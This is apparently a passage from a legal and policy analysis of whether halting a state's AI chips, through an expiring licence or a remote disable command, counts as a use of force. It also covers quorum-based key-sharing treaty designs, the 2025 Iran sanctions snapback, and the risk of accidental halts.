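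The Tallinn Manual lists eight factors that are likely to influence whether states classify an operation as a use of force. Some, such as severity and state involvement, would be the same for a lapse and a disabling command with equal results. Others favour the lapse, which is less immediate because the chips keep running until the current week's licence expires, and less invasive because Supplier does not enter any computer system. The lapse also does better on presumptive legality, since international law generally leaves states free to withhold goods and services. But the manual offers these factors as predictions of how governments will react, so they carry less weight than a legal test that a court would have to apply.

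### Can an omission be force?

No court has had to decide whether a refusal to supply is a use of force. The wording of Article 2(4) weighs against it, because "use" suggests an action. Pobjie (2024), in *The Meaning of Prohibited ‘Use of Force’ in International Law*, reads the text as strongly indicating that force requires at least an intended action.

States have come closest to accepting force by omission in the General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression. *Anomalous Examples of ‘Use of Force’ and Non-‘Use of Force’*, another chapter of *Prohibited Force*, discusses the definition's more unusual entries. One covers soldiers who are in a country by agreement and stay after the agreement ends. They may never fire a shot, and the wrong is their failure to leave. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach to Uganda, whose troops remained in the Democratic Republic of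 the Congo after the Congolese government had withdrawn its consent. Another entry is a naval blockade, in which the ships may only sit and wait.

These examples show that a state can violate Article 2(4) without taking any new action. They are poor precedents for Recipient because each involves armed forces that are ready to fight. Supplier's licensing involves no troops in Recipient, and no one will use armed force to stop unlicensed chips from running.

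Under a third entry in the definition, a state commits aggression if it allows another state to launch an attack from its territory. Scholars read this as requiring something close to active collusion, so merely failing to prevent the attack is not enough, even though "allows" sounds like an omission.

German criminal law comes closer to Recipient's situation. German courts have held that a landlord who turns off the heating to make a tenant pay the rent may be using force, partly because the cold can damage the tenant's health. Pobjie mentions this crime to show how judges can weigh several factors when none is decisive, and does not suggest that Article 2(4) covers turning off the heating. German courts also set a low threshold for force, since turning a key can be enough. Even so, the example shows that stopping a supply can look violent when someone depends on it.

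Governments sometimes describe interference with water supplies as an act of war. After an attack on tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, India announced that it was suspending its part in the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty, which divides shared rivers between India and Pakistan. Pakistan warned that it would treat any tampering with the flow as an "act of war", according to South Asian Voices (2025). India says the suspension is neither an attack nor an act of war, according to Down To Earth's *Indus Waters Treaty*. *International law & Indus wars*, an article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, argues that India is breaking the law on force by using its dams as a weapon.

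"Act of war" is a political warning, not the Charter's term, and the two governments contradict each other. The dispute also resembles case B more than case A, because the river reaches Pakistan unless somebody holds it back, whereas Recipient's chips in case A halt unless somebody sends a file. Pobjie includes diverting a river among the methods that might amount to force without an explosion, but that too is an action by a state.

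### A hospital and a power grid

Suppose 200 of Recipient's chips run patient monitoring in its main hospitals, and Supplier knows this. In one version, Supplier sends a disable command at three in the morning, the alarms fail and twelve patients die. In the other, Supplier refuses to renew the licences, the hospitals search for a week without finding a substitute, and twelve patients die when the chips halt.

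The argument for treating a licence lapse and remote disabling alike is that governments have repeatedly said the method does not matter. Germany looks at the effects of an operation rather than the means, and twelve deaths are the same effect either way. The week's delay should not help Supplier either. Pobjie points out that some of the worst effects of nuclear weapons are also delayed, and that directness depends on how many steps lie between the act and the harm.

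The argument for treating the lapse and the command differently is that the scale-and-effects test is for judging whether an operation is serious enough to be force, and deadly effects alone do not make something an operation. A state that stops exporting insulin may cause far more than twelve deaths. Its conduct may be cruel and may breach a treaty, but states have not called it force. In 1945 they limited the prohibition to armed force and left out economic measures, however harmful. I think this argument is the stronger one for case A. It means that the command is probably force and the disclosed lapse is not, which is the largest legal difference that the choice of mechanism makes.

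Even the command is not certain to count as a use of force. Pobjie doubts that cyber operations against an electricity grid cause harm directly enough, although a power cut can kill people in a hospital. CCDCOE describes a growing consensus that indirect consequences also count. A command that switches off hospital monitors has fewer steps between act and death than one that cuts the power to the building, so Recipient should find it easier to show that the harm is direct in the hospital case than in the grid case.

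Suppose the chips help balance Recipient's power grid, and stopping them blacks out a region for two days without hurting anyone or damaging equipment. CCDCOE doubts that such a blackout is force, even when hackers cause it. On that view, neither the lapse nor the command is force, so Recipient would have to rely on sovereignty, where the two still differ. If the blackout wrecked a power station's turbines, the command would again look much more like force than the lapse.

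Whether Supplier's act is a breach of sovereignty or a use of force matters more to Supplier than to Recipient. Recipient may use force in reply only if it has suffered an armed attack, which is a higher threshold than a use of force. CCDCOE notes that Recipient's other unilateral responses are the same whichever rule Supplier broke. Recipient could also ask the UN Security Council to treat either stoppage as a threat to the peace. If Recipient had wronged Supplier first, Supplier might excuse a breach of sovereignty as a countermeasure, but it could never excuse a use of force as one.

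If the hospital's chips were the ones in case D, Supplier could not rely on the word "use" in its defence, because it planted the timer itself. It might say that it meant the timer for smuggled chips and only later decided to stop the hospital's. That would cast doubt on whether it planned the deaths when it sent the update, but the update would still be an act rather than an omission. A court could reasonably treat planting the timer and halting the chips as one operation, as it would with a logic bomb.

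## Treaty terms that decide who must act

In every case so far, Supplier has held the only key. An AI agreement would probably spread that power, since few governments would let a rival decide each week whether their data centres may run. Petrie suggested in 2024 that a licence might need signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds, so that someone who stole one private key could not sign licences alone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips with a built-in processor that enforces rules. The power to write those rules could belong to the chip's owner or, at the other extreme, to "a quorum of states".

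Negotiators would have to decide whether the chips run by default until enough states agree to stop them, or stop by default unless enough states agree to keep them running. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists both kinds of control: expiring licences, and hardware that can shut down large clusters remotely or automatically.

### Seven keys and five signatures

Suppose seven states each hold a key to Recipient's 10,000 chips, and the treaty requires signatures from two-thirds of them, rounded up to five. Any three states can block a decision by refusing to sign, because only four signatures remain. Their refusal stops the chips if the signatures are needed to renew the licence, but keeps them running if the signatures are needed to disable them.

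When at least five states agree on whether the chips should run, both rules give the result those states want. When the states split four to three in either direction, the default decides the outcome, so the chips halt under the renewal rule and keep running under the disabling rule.

With a threshold of four signatures, the default would not matter as long as all seven states took part, since one side would always have four. The default matters because negotiators ask for more than a simple majority, usually to reassure states that fear being outvoted. Recipient might also insist on holding one of the seven keys. It would then need two allies to keep its chips running under the disabling rule, but four under the renewal rule.

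| What happens | Five must sign to renew | Five must sign to disable |
|---|---|---|
| The states split four to three | The chips halt when their licences run out | The chips keep running |
| One state loses its key | Any two of the other six can stop the chips | Any two of the other six can keep them running |
| Three states lose their keys | Nobody can renew, and the chips become useless | Nobody can ever disable the chips |
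| The line to Recipient is cut | The chips halt unless licences arrive another way | The chips keep running, because no command arrives |

Replacing a lost key may be difficult. In Petrie's 2025 design, the states could not register a new public key on chips already sold, because the keys are part of the wiring. In the 2024 design, the manufacturer could replace a lost key with a firmware update, but it could also use an update to swap all seven keys for one of its own. A treaty that shares out the keys therefore needs to control the firmware as well.

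The last row of the table shows a serious weakness of the disabling rule. Recipient could unplug its data centre if it expected a command, whereas unplugging would not help it under the renewal rule.

The treaty can also set a different default from the hardware's. Suppose the chips need a new licence every week, but the treaty requires a secretariat to sign it automatically unless five states object. The chips still stop if nobody signs, but three states can keep them running by refusing to object, as under the disabling rule. This would let the states stop offline chips without giving a minority of three the power to shut them down. It works only if the secretariat's key can renew a licence by itself. If the hardware needs five national signatures, three states can stop the chips by withholding theirs, regardless of the treaty's terms, although doing so may breach the treaty.

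### Who answers for a failed quorum?

Suppose the treaty guarantees renewal as long as Recipient respects a training limit. Recipient respects it, but three of the seven states refuse to sign the renewal and the chips stop working. Whom Recipient can hold responsible depends on who gave the guarantee.

If each of the seven states promised to sign, only the three that refused have broken their promises. Under Article 47 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state may bring a claim against each of them, though it cannot recover more than it lost. It may also bring a claim against one without the others. In 1992 the International Court of Justice let Nauru sue Australia alone over phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had shared responsibility for administering the island.

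If exactly three states refuse to sign, any one of them could have supplied the fifth signature. If four refuse, each can truthfully argue that its own signature would have made no difference, because the chips would still have halted. If that argument alone decided blame, three refusing states would be at fault but four would not, which is absurd.

The Court avoided this problem in the dispute over Macedonia's entry to NATO. NATO invites new members by consensus, and Greece argued that the decision not to invite Macedonia was NATO's. The Court held that it only had to decide whether Greece's own conduct had broken its promise not to object, not how far the objection had caused NATO's decision. Recipient could use the same reasoning against each state that refused to sign.

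How much each state would owe is less certain. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania had to pay for all the damage even though it had probably not laid the mines. This suggests that one refusing state might have to pay for the whole loss.

The treaty could instead provide that "the parties shall ensure" that compliant chips stay licensed. All seven states would then have promised that result, and the four that signed might be in breach along with the three that did not. A careful government would prefer to promise only that it will sign.

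If only an organisation made the promise, Recipient would have to claim against the organisation, which might have very little money. The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that supported the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member governments, and the House of Lords held in 1989 that the members were not liable for the Council's debts. That ruling was on English law, but the International Law Commission's 2011 articles on international organisations take a similar starting position, that a state is not responsible for an organisation's wrongful act merely because it is a member. A member can be responsible if it accepted responsibility or led the injured party to rely on it, or if it used the organisation to avoid its own obligations. Recipient should therefore ask for promises from the states as well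 as from the organisation.

Under the disabling rule, Recipient's chips keep running if too few states sign the command, so any complaint would come from states that wanted the chips stopped. Those states would need to show that the others had a duty to sign. If the quorum is met, the five signatures show which states acted. A missing renewal is harder to interpret, because a state may have refused, missed the deadline or lost its key. A treaty that uses renewals should require every refusing state to say so in writing and give its reasons.

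### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council has already used a default to get round a veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions, and the Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. The Council normally needs nine of its fifteen votes, and no veto from its five permanent members, to adopt a resolution. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the negotiators worried that one of the five would veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal.

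They solved this by changing what the Council would vote on. The resolution, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), lets any state in the deal notify the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance". The Council must then vote within 30 days on whether to continue the sanctions relief. If the Council does not adopt a resolution to continue the relief, the old sanctions return automatically.

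Galbraith (2015), in *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal*, connects this to an older proposal by the lawyer David Caron. Once the Council has adopted a measure with no end date, a permanent member can veto any attempt to end it, which Caron called the "reverse veto". He suggested that the measure itself include an easier way to end it. Resolution 2231 did this for sanctions relief, which a single permanent member could end by vetoing its continuation. In a comment, *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, Galbraith (2021) called the clause a "trigger termination" that any one of seven countries could use.

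The relief continued by default until somebody complained, so it was not quite like an expiring licence. A complaint set a deadline, after which the relief would end unless the Council had acted.

#### August and September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on 28 August 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), they cited a stock of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit. They had offered to extend the deal if Iran gave inspectors access again, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed on inspections in early September, but the agreement contained no deadlines, and nobody could have checked before the 30 days ended that Iran was carrying it out.

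On 19 September, Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in the Council to continue the relief, nine states voted against and two abstained (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin. The Western states treated the sanctions as back in force from 28 September.

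The vote to continue the relief fell five short, so nobody needed a veto to stop it. But the default still decided the result, because under the ordinary rule the three European states would have had to propose a resolution restoring the sanctions. The nine states that opposed the relief would have been just enough to pass that resolution, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

#### Was it lawful?

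Russia, China and Iran said that the notification was void and gave three reasons, which Sedehi (2026) sets out in *UN Sanctions on Iran*. They said that the Europeans had not tried in good faith to settle the dispute, had broken the deal themselves and so could not rely on it, and had skipped the deal's own procedure. Under that procedure, a complaint goes to a joint commission, then to foreign ministers and an advisory board, before it can reach the Council. The Europeans had started the procedure in 2020, but the commission never met. The Europeans had also once used the same argument against Iran, when it cut back its commitments after the United States left the deal.

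The British ambassador replied that the resolution required only a notification. *Snapback*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, also describes the three states as fully within their rights. The wording of Resolution 2231 favours them, because the 30 days run from a state's notification of what it "believes" to be a serious failure, and the resolution only "encourages" the parties to use the deal's procedure first. The argument about procedure is still reasonable, because the deal was annexed to the resolution and puts those steps before a complaint to the Council.

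Russia, which was on the losing side, maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it. The committee that oversees the sanctions decides by consensus, so either Russia or China can block it, and The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported in September that the committee had no chair. A week later, eleven states voted to renew the mandate of the expert panel that was supposed to monitor the sanctions, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The need to renew, which had worked against Iran's supporters in 2025, helped them this time.

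A chip treaty with a similar clause would leave the losing side with fewer options. A government that thinks the UN sanctions are void can keep trading with Iran, whereas Recipient's chips would halt even if Recipient were right about the law. The treaty would therefore need a quick way to decide, while the chips were still running, whether a complaint was valid.

Drafters can use Resolution 2231 as a model, but it is not a legal authority on chips. Paragraph 27 says the provisions of the Iran nuclear deal should not set precedents for other states or for principles of international law.

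### Sanctions that expire

The European Union's main economic sanctions on Russia, which date from 2014, have the opposite default to the snapback clause. They expire after six months unless every member state agrees to renew them, so one government can end them by refusing. In January 2025 Hungary held up the renewal until a few days before the deadline, and agreed after the European Commission gave it assurances about energy supplies. That December the EU moved its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets to a different legal basis, partly so that the freeze would no longer need a unanimous vote every six months.

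Expiry can help either the state under pressure or the states applying it, depending on whether a permission or a restriction expires. Opponents of an expiring permission can end it by refusing to renew it, as with Recipient's licences. States friendly to the target can end an expiring restriction in the same way.

A chip treaty could let Supplier refuse a licence for 60 days, then require it to resume signing licences unless five of the seven states confirmed the refusal. This would let Supplier respond quickly to a danger, but not keep the chips idle for years on its own judgment.

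### Terms that make a refusal easier to defend

Several terms would help Supplier present a refusal as ordinary non-cooperation, and each answers a different legal objection.

| Term | What it could provide | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed expiry | The treaty and sale documents describe the timer, its length and who signs | Supplier violated Recipient's sovereignty with a function it never accepted |
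| Stated conditions | A complete list of grounds for refusal, all connected with the chips | Supplier is using renewal to coerce Recipient on an unrelated matter |
| Notice | Thirty days' written warning, with reasons | Supplier acted in bad faith or went back on an assurance |
| Grace period | The chips keep working for two weeks after a missed renewal | The stop was disproportionate, or Supplier broke its promise through mere delay |
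| Protected civilian uses | Year-long licences for hospitals and emergency services | The stop endangered life, and might amount to force |
| Review | An independent panel decides within a month whether Supplier had grounds | Supplier judged its own case and made a mistake |

Resolution 2231 contains early versions of some of these. If the state that complained told the Council within the 30 days that the problem was resolved, the relief continued. Certain civil nuclear projects, such as rebuilding the Arak reactor to an agreed design, stayed exempt after the sanctions returned. The resolution also kept the returning sanctions from applying retroactively to existing contracts, but only if the work also complied with the old sanctions, so a company whose contract those sanctions prohibited got little protection. A chip treaty could give more protection by letting every licence already issued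 run to its end.

Civilian uses are hard to protect because a licence in Petrie's 2024 design covers any kind of work, so a chip with a hospital licence could also train a weapons model. Supplier could probably accept that risk if 200 of 10,000 chips were protected, but would need inspectors if Recipient wanted to protect 5,000.

By accepting these terms, Supplier also gives up the discretion over renewal it had in case A. Once a treaty lists the only grounds for refusal, Supplier has in effect promised to renew in all other circumstances, and refusing on any other ground is a breach. In return, the terms make a justified refusal much safer, so they suit a supplier that mainly wants to enforce safety limits, while one that wants general political leverage would do better without them.

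If refusing a licence is an export restriction under GATT, Recipient's agreement to these treaty terms might not make the refusal lawful. In a 2015 dispute between Peru and Guatemala, the WTO's Appellate Body was reluctant to let two members set aside WTO rules through a separate trade agreement. Supplier might still have to rely on GATT's security exception.

### The cost of stopping by default

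An expiring licence can stop chips that every keyholder wants to keep running. Suppose each of the seven states misses the weekly deadline one week in twenty because of holidays, broken equipment or a slow ministry, and that these failures are independent. The chance that three or more states miss the same deadline, which would halt the chips, is about 0.4% in any given week. Over 52 weeks, the chance of at least one unintended halt is roughly 18%. If the treaty required all seven signatures, an unintended halt would occur in about 30% of weeks.

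Petrie suggests letting a chip store several licences to avoid needless interruptions. With one spare week's licence, the chips would halt only after two failed weeks in a row, and the yearly risk of a needless halt would fall below one in a thousand. The real risk would be higher, because a war or a large network failure could hit several states at once. Spare licences would also delay a deliberate halt, which is a problem if the halt is meant to stop something dangerous.

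Under the disabling rule, five states would have to sign a command by mistake to cause the same accident. But with the same unreliable ministries, there would be a 0.4% chance that states that had unanimously decided to disable the chips failed to produce five signatures in the week they were needed. The disabling rule is probably better for chips that mostly run hospitals and banks. The renewal rule makes more sense for the largest training clusters, where an accidental halt costs money but a failure to stop could be much worse.

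States that depend on foreign licences will also look for ways to stop depending on them. The European Union spent billions of euros on Galileo, its own satellite-navigation system, partly because the American military controls GPS. China was already developing its own AI chips because of American export controls, and a weekly licence would give it one more reason. A disable command would have a similar effect, but a chip owner who needs a new licence every week is reminded of the dependence each time. If Recipient eventually builds or buys chips that need no foreign signature, Supplier loses its leverage, and the other keyholders lose their means of stopping a dangerous training run on those chips.
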